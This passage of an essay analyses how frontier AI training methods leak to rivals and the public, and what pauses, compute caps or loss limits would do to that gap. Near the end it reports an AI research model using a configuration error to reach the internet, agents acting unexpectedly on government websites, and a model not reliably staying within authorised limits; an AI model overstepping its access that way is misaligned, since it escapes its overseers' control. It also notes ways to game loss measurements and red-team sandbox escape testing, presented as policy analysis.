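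This kind of copying will be hard to stop while the models are on sale. Lawfare argued in 2026 that resellers make too much money for the grey market to disappear, and that punishing particular companies would be more effective but keeps conflicting with wider US–China trade policy. In mid-June Washington was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but did not.

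### Better weights, little new understanding

If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 partly on Claude's reasoning, everyone who downloaded K3 got some of Claude's ability. But Moonshot did not release the transcripts of that reasoning or the software that collected and cleaned them, and even Moonshot did not learn how Anthropic had trained Claude.

Distillation can make the published record misleading. A developer that wants to hide its copying will leave the copied data out of its technical report. Anyone who follows the report then gets a weaker model, and may blame their own engineering rather than the lack of a few million answers from Claude. Distillation also reduces the pressure to work out the original method, which a developer might otherwise have done and published.

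A commercially available model can also spread some skill by doing research for customers. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and study model architecture, and that Z.ai had used it to write tasks and filter training data. Such customers get competent help with AI engineering and own the results, though they don't necessarily get Anthropic's methods.

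Withholding a model does not keep its abilities exclusive for long if a rival sells one nearly as good. Z.ai gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills because of Anthropic's safeguards and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model instead. In late September, about half a year after Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking.

### Leaks and theft

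Some unpublished methods become public through leaks. In July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release and about eleven months after OpenAI had finished training it, SemiAnalysis published what it said were details of the model, including its approximate size, its mixture-of-experts design and the amount of training text. OpenAI never confirmed them. Readers learned the outline of the design, but not the data or how to keep such a large training run stable.

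People who steal methods usually don't want to publish them. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. None of the files were published.

*AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in other companies' software. A hostile intruder could have taken years of messages about which runs failed and what people tried next. Such messages are about the closest thing to a written record of tacit skill. OpenAI also does much of its work on Slack.

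Theft is the hardest of these losses to put a date on, because a company that steals a method has a strong incentive to claim the method as its own. Cottier left espionage out of the GPT-3 case studies because it did not seem to have mattered by 2022. Others now take it more seriously. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume that Chinese companies benefit from stealing American algorithms as well as from distilling American models.

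### Working it out again

Rediscovering a method takes longer to start than copying it, but researchers who get it working themselves gain more. They end up with the idea, the settings and the skill.

Rediscovering an unpublished method is much easier for researchers who know that a solution exists. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest help to those who built similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but they had not realised how useful such models would be, or how predictably they would improve with size. OpenAI's launch of o1 gave DeepSeek a similar hint.

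Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier work on how performance improves with scale, another developer would have made one of those discoveries within about six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. On that estimate, withholding both would have gained OpenAI perhaps half a year over other labs. The public might have waited far longer, because the next lab to make the discovery could also have kept it secret.

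Outside researchers can also rediscover a method before the lab that uses it discloses it. The DAPO paper reported in March 2025 that the standard clip limit was too tight, six months before DeepSeek revealed its own setting.

### Whether secrets can be kept

In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) quotes it at length. The researcher argued that open developers were overtaking both companies and that "keeping our technology secret was always a tenuous proposition". Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies, the researcher wrote, so Google should assume that those companies knew everything it knew.

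The memo's most striking evidence was a set of scores that GPT-4 had given to small models built on Meta's LLaMA, with ChatGPT's score set at 100 per cent. LLaMA itself got 68 per cent. Two weeks later a version called Alpaca got 76, and a week after that Vicuna got 92, just behind Google's Bard on 93.

But Alpaca learned from an OpenAI model's answers, and Vicuna from people's conversations with ChatGPT. Both were distilled from OpenAI's models and built on a base model that Meta had paid for. Gudibande and colleagues tested models of this kind later in May 2023 and found that they imitated ChatGPT's style much better than its factual accuracy. Human raters often missed the difference, so GPT-4 may have too.

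The memo was more accurate about rivals. Google and Anthropic both had models comparable to GPT-4 within about a year of its release, and an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, followed in July 2024. Open models still trail closed ones by months, though the memo predicted they would pull ahead.

Labs have sometimes kept their work private for a year or more. DeepMind kept Gopher quiet for a year. If Reuters was right about Q*, OpenAI had the core of its reasoning method for about fourteen months before DeepSeek published an equivalent. OpenAI has still not published the data recipe for GPT-4, more than three and a half years after its release, or the full method behind o1. Some of these details have probably lost their value as better methods replaced them. But a lab can keep its advantage if it finds new methods before the old ones become public. If each method stays secret for a year, a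 lab that keeps finding new ones will always have a year's worth of unpublished methods.

These cases also understate how long secrets last, because outsiders can't date methods that are still secret. They suggest that a big idea behind a visible product tends to reach rival labs within about a year and the public somewhat later. Data, graders and the many small choices in a training run can stay private for as long as a lab wants, unless an employee leaves or someone breaks in.

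The delays below are rough judgements based on the cases in this section. Each delay starts at a lab's first use of the method, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Route | Typical delay | Who gets the result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' own papers | 4 to 12 months around 2020; now often never | Everyone | Active labs that are willing to publish |
| Open developers' reports | Weeks after the developer's own launch | Everyone | Active open labs with outside compute |
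| Staff changing employers | 6 to 12 months after they leave | A rival | Free staff, and compute at the new employer |
| Distillation | Weeks to months after a model goes on sale | The copier; everyone, if it releases the weights | Sold models and some outside compute |
| Leaks and theft | Unpredictable; about 11 months for GPT-4's design | Usually the thief, sometimes everyone | Files or people at a lab, whether or not it is still training |
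| Independent rediscovery | 2 to 18 months for big ideas; no upper limit for the rest | The discoverer; everyone, if it publishes | Outside compute and free staff; sold models provide clues |

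## Whether a pause freezes the public level below the frontier

Most of the routes by which methods leave the labs need somebody who is still training models, selling them, hiring or publishing. If a pause stopped all of that, public knowledge might get stuck at its level on the first day. The argument runs as follows:

1. When the pause begins, the leading labs know useful methods that are missing from the published record.
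2. The record improves only because active labs publish, sell models that others copy, and lose staff to other employers.
3. A pause stops all of this.
4. The floor therefore stays where it was, below the frontier.

The conclusion also depends on the labs retaining what they know. If they lost some of that knowledge during the pause, the frontier would fall towards the public level even if the public level stayed the same.

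### The gap on the first day

The labs' lead on the first day of a pause is the least doubtful part of the argument. Teams outside the labs could still improve during the pause, because the published record may contain more than anyone has used. For example, nobody outside the labs has had the chips to try Marin's recipe at frontier scale, and a team could spend the first years of a pause mastering papers that came out just before it. This would improve the team without raising the public level, which already includes everything people could recover from the record. It would also help a government laboratory that opened in the third year of a pause, because the laboratory could hire people who knew the public methods well.

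A pause that began now would probably start with a larger gap than one that began in 2025. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before. When the labs are improving quickly, a published record that is twelve months out of date is missing more than it would be in a slow year.

### Discovery outside the labs

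The public record also improves through work done outside the leading labs. Public researchers found the fixes in DAPO without OpenAI's help, and contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun invented a new optimizer. If a pause bound only the leading labs, this work would continue.

Some public research could continue even under a very low limit on chips. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real training, so the 16 chips in MIRI's draft treaty would perform about 6.4 × 10^15. They could finish one of Patel and Han's largest pretraining experiments, at 10^19 operations, in about 26 minutes. The speedrun uses only eight chips. In principle, 16 chips could repeat the training of Marin's Snowball in about seven months. The chip limit alone would still allow a good deal of research, which MIRI's draft relies on separate research controls to restrict.

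Existing AI models make it easier for people outside the labs to discover better methods. Everyone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep it through a pause. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research, which found these skills growing fast enough to become hard to measure. Outsiders could use a model like this to read every published paper, guess what the labs might be doing, and try thousands of small variations. Knowing that better methods exist would also help them.

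But outsiders would still have to test even a good guess, and many of the labs' methods help only in very large training runs. Small experiments can't confirm that a method keeps a run of 10^26 operations stable. Outsiders also can't use a model to rediscover a private dataset. With AI help and few chips, they would probably recover a large share of the small-scale methods but few of the large-scale ones.

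### Leaks after the pause begins

Methods would also keep spreading for a while. If Google DeepMind still holds "strategic" papers for six months, those held when the pause began would come out within the next six months, unless the pause banned publication. Non-compete clauses of up to a year would expire. Researchers with no frontier models to build would have more reason to leave, and if the pause bound only the leading labs, they could take their skills to a company that was still training models.

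Labs might publish old methods more freely once they could no longer use them, depending on how long they expect the pause to last. A lab that expects to restart in six months has a strong reason to keep its best methods secret until then, while one that expects to wait ten years would lose much less by publishing them.

Distillation would continue as long as labs sold access to their models. Some pause proposals would increase sales by pushing labs to use their chips to serve customers. Copiers could then collect more of the models' answers, but without new models on sale, they could only catch up with the old ones.

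A pause therefore stops the public record from improving only if it covers training, research and publication, and applies to both the leading labs and those behind them.

### A simple model

A small calculation shows how these forces combine. Let *P* be the labs' private level of knowledge and *F* the floor, both measured in months of the labs' progress before the pause. Each month the floor rises by a share *s* of the remaining gap, as methods leak, and by an amount *d* that outsiders discover for themselves:

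*F*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*t*) + *s*[*P*(*t*) − *F*(*t*)] + *d*

If the private level changes by *g* a month, the gap *G* = *P* − *F* follows

*G*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *s*)*G*(*t*) + *g* − *d*

so the gap widens whenever *g* is larger than *d* + *sG*.

Nobody has measured *s* or *d*, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the gap is 12 months, at the low end of the estimates for fully open models. Before the pause, *g* is 1 by definition. If 5 per cent of the gap leaks each month and outsiders discover another 0.4 months' worth of progress themselves, the floor also rises by 0.05 × 12 + 0.4 = 1 month per month, and the gap stays at 12 months until a pause changes these rates.

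| What happens | *g* | *s* | *d* | Gap after 2 years | Gap after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leaders stop | 0 | 5% | 0.4 | None; closes after 18 months | None |
| All large training stops, but research continues | 0.5 | 2% | 0.1 | 15.1 months | 17.6 months |
| Research and publication stop too | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Everything stops and private skill decays | −2% of the gap | 0 | 0 | 7.4 months | 3.6 months |

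If only the leaders stop, followers catch up with the frontier, which is the usual objection to a halt by American companies alone. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump said in September the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

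Both points hold in the model. In the first year of the halt, followers make about 9 months' worth of progress instead of 12, and they slow down further as they run out of things to copy. They still catch up, after about 14 months if leaks supplied 30 per cent of their progress before the pause and after about 30 months if leaks supplied 90 per cent. Lifland and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest if the American agencies are right that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and much weaker if Kimi K3's new architecture is more typical of how those companies progress.

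**Research continues without large training runs.** The labs still find new methods, but at half their old speed. They also publish less and sell no better models, so less of their work reaches outsiders. Outsiders lose their large runs too, and discover less. Over five years, the gap grows to nearly 18 months. If methods improve sixfold a year, an outsider would then need about 14 times as much compute as a lab to get the same result, up from 6 times on the first day. Benchmarks wouldn't show the wider gap, since nobody would be training new frontier models with the new methods.

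If the leak stayed at 5 per cent a month, after two years the gap would instead have shrunk to about 9 months. Whether a halt on large training runs widens the gap therefore depends on how well the labs keep secrets during it.

If a pause also stops research and publication, the public level stays frozen, but only as long as nothing leaks. Leaks that closed half a per cent of the remaining gap each month would close about a quarter of the original gap in five years.

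**Private skill decays** during a pause, which lowers the frontier while the public level stays the same. If the labs lost 2 per cent of their lead each month, half of it would be gone in under three years. Labs can store code, logs and internal messages for years, but they would much sooner lose the judgement of an engineer who has rescued a failing run. The labs' own AI models might slow the decay by explaining old code to new staff, if the pause allowed anyone to run them. The public level could also fall, because people have to maintain public software and remember how to use it.

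The model simplifies by treating every method as equally likely to leak, which favours catching up. Suppose half of the 12-month gap consists of ideas, which leak at 10 per cent a month, and the other half consists of data and tacit skill, which never leak. The average leak rate is still 5 per cent a month at first. If the frontier stays constant and outsiders discover nothing themselves, a uniform leak would cut the gap to about 3.5 months in two years and almost nothing in five. If only the ideas leak, the gap would stop shrinking at about 6 months. The second case is closer to what happened after R1, when the main idea spread quickly but the environments and graders did not.

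### MIRI's agreement and Plan A

MIRI's proposed international agreement, also called Plan S, comes closest to a freeze. Its draft restricts research as well as chips, so both the labs and outsiders would largely stop doing AI research. The gap would stay the same at first and then shrink if the labs' teams scattered.

MIRI sees improving public methods as a danger, because they would make a small hidden cluster more powerful. If outsiders kept improving pretraining at the 1.9-fold yearly rate that Patel and Han found, then after five years 16 chips could do the work that takes about 400 today. A treaty on chips therefore also needs to cover research. But controls on research would also leave a laboratory that restarts with no better public methods than it had on the first day of the pause.

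*AI 2040: Plan A* takes almost the opposite approach. It is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, for an international effort to control how fast frontier AI advances. According to backslashN, the plan would make algorithmic progress public because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use it dangerously. Research would continue, and outsiders would learn the results soon after the labs did, so in the model *s* would be close to 1 and the gap would nearly disappear.

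The outcome then depends on finding the clusters. Since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. Nesov points out that the strongest models may have used more, which would leave some time, but not much. If Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations, a sixfold yearly improvement would bring that down to 10^26 in about seven months.

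A training run of 10^26 operations still takes about 32,000 H100s working for three months, and a violator would find it hard to hide that many. If published methods became six times more efficient each year, then after two years about 900 H100s could get the same result in the same time, and those would be much easier to hide. Faster public progress would therefore require inspectors to find smaller clusters. Plan A would presumably slow that progress, which would give inspectors more time.

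### Moving chips from research to customers

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder scheme that could start before any treaty. Companies would log what their chips do, sort the work into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the shares after an independent auditor had checked them. They would then cut the capabilities share. In an illustrative disclosure, 64 per cent of compute goes to capabilities research and 2 per cent to customer conversations that feed back into training. When those two shares are cut to about 20 per cent combined, the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

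Larsen and Dean suggest a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would cause a one-year delay to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

The labs' private methods would keep improving in that year, but more slowly. By Tadepalli's formula, cutting the capabilities share from 66 to 15 per cent with the same staff would multiply the pace by (15/66)^0.45, or about 0.51. If the cap applied only to the leading companies and everyone else carried on as before, a 12-month gap in the simple model would shrink to about 7 months after a year. The labs would also use a larger share of their chips to serve customers, so their models would remain widely available to copy.

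Some private research would escape the cap. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a definition that auditors could use. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds AI up, but they treat anything that needs little compute as negligible. That is sensible for measuring chip use, but it means a lab could spend the year thinking up methods, trying them on small models and saving the best for later. The lab would know less about which methods worked at full size, because large experiments would count towards the cap.

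### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's proposal would limit how good a base model may become, regardless of the compute used to train it. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, using pretraining loss and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the pace METR measured for 2026, or in a year and a half to two years at OpenAI's long-run average pace.

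OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, hopes the whole field will adopt such limits. Mowshowitz reports that Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, thinks loss may not be exactly the right measure but is much better than compute alone. Tenobrus's reason is that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A lab with secret methods could build a much stronger model while staying under a compute cap, but a loss limit would still apply to that model.

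A limit on loss could close the visible gap in model performance while the hidden gap in methods widens. Suppose every developer agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70. The leading labs would get there first and wait, and the others would eventually catch up, so their base models would look equally good. Meanwhile, the leaders could be working out how to reach 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, or how to reach 0.65 as soon as the limit moved. Outsiders would not know about this work unless the labs told them.

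Kaplan raised this problem in response to Pachocki. In Lorica's summary, labs under a pretraining limit could use the wait to find better ways to train. They would also have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems and doesn't show up in pretraining loss.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the unused methods an overhang. Other actors could steal them or pick them up from leaks. A company that broke the limit, or any company if the limit loosened, could use them to catch up very quickly, perhaps almost to where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to restrict research on pretraining methods as well as large pretraining runs.

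They support the loss limit even without that addition, for a good reason. An overhang does harm overall only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained now, and developers may never use all of it if governments lift the limit slowly or not at all. They also note that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. A company that moves chips to serving customers could move them back, and a wait before using a new model for research leaves a strong model idle. These overhangs differ in who holds the unused advantage, and a secret method is much easier to copy than a data centre.

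They are more worried about reinforcement learning. They think existing base models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then get around the loss limit by building smarter AI without a better base model. If so, the closed frontier would keep rising despite the limit, and followers would still be chasing it, much as they are now.

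A company could also cheat by inflating its model's measured loss. Larsen and colleagues point out that a very capable model could avoid the letter Z by giving it zero probability, which would make its measured loss infinite. An auditor would spot that at once, but subtler tricks could make the frontier look lower than it is. Loss can also mislead when companies report it honestly. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token and would put Anthropic closer to a common limit with an equally good model. Measuring loss per byte would remove that particular difference.

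### What a compute cap would allow

A compute cap determines which developers must stop, so it can either close the gap or freeze it. Epoch AI estimates that, among leading open-weight models from late 2025 and early 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with 4.2 × 10^24 operations, GLM-4.7 with 4.4 × 10^24 and Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24.

| Cap on one training run | Compared with those three models | Likely effect on the gap |
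|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 17 to 24 times as large | Followers have plenty of room to grow, so the gap narrows |
| 10^25 operations | About twice as large | Followers can continue at roughly their size in early 2026, so the gap narrows more slowly |
| 10^24 operations | A fourth to a sixth as large | Leaders and followers both stop large runs, so research and leaks decide |

If a pause turned the 10^26 training-compute threshold in California's and New York's laws into a cap, the cap would not stop even Anthropic from training most of its 2026 models. The 10^25 threshold that Anthropic prefers would be much stricter for the leading labs, but it would still allow anyone to train a model like Kimi K2.5.

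Kimi K2.5 also shows that a cap on training compute may restrict capability very little. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, and it puts Kimi K2.5 at less than a tenth of that. Kimi came out nearly six months later and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, against 150.0 for GPT-5. A cap of 10^25 operations in 2025 would have forbidden GPT-5 but allowed a model almost as good a few months later. However, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may have needed answers from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to reach that score, and a cap on the leading labs would have left it with weaker answers to learn from.

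MIRI's limit on chips is far tighter than any cap in the table. A cluster of 16 H100s would take 21 to 29 years to train one of the three open models. A violator could still download and adapt one of them in an afternoon.

### OpenAI's halt in September 2026

There have been two short halts by a leading lab alone, both at OpenAI. The first came in July, after the Hugging Face breach. In mid-August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI announced the second halt on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites during the summer. According to Condon, the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again.

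OpenAI gave a fuller account four weeks later. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company said it had stopped training because one of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, so the halt lasted about a week.

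The halt may also have been narrower than the headlines suggested. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models. Pretraining may have continued throughout. If so, the halt covered only one stage of training at one company, with no known limit on devising new methods.

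A single lab can't freeze the frontier if another lab is level with it. After OpenAI's halt began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Kimi matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so OpenAI's halt had no effect on that measurement of the open-weight lag.

OpenAI was slightly behind by November. Willison (2026) noted that its new GPT-6.2 Astra was not scoring quite as high as Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. The halt lasted only a week, which is too short to explain much of the gap. At the pace METR measured, OpenAI's pretraining loss falls by about 0.003 in a week, too little to see on the chart. OpenAI had also just held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which probably set it back more than the missing week of training. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes that model as more persistent at completing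 tasks but not reliable enough about staying within what it was authorized to do.

The open-weight releases are no better as evidence that followers catch up during a halt. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 within days of OpenAI's July announcement, so it must have trained the model before the announcement. Even K3.1 Pro was probably well under way by late September. A very large training run takes three or four months, so anything followers gain from a halt would take at least that long to appear in their models.

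The September halt shows that a lab can stop for a week and restart without losing its knowledge. OpenAI kept its staff and files, and came back with better security. It also disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that it had found while testing its defences. The disclosure helped other companies protect their software, but they learned nothing from it about training a frontier model.
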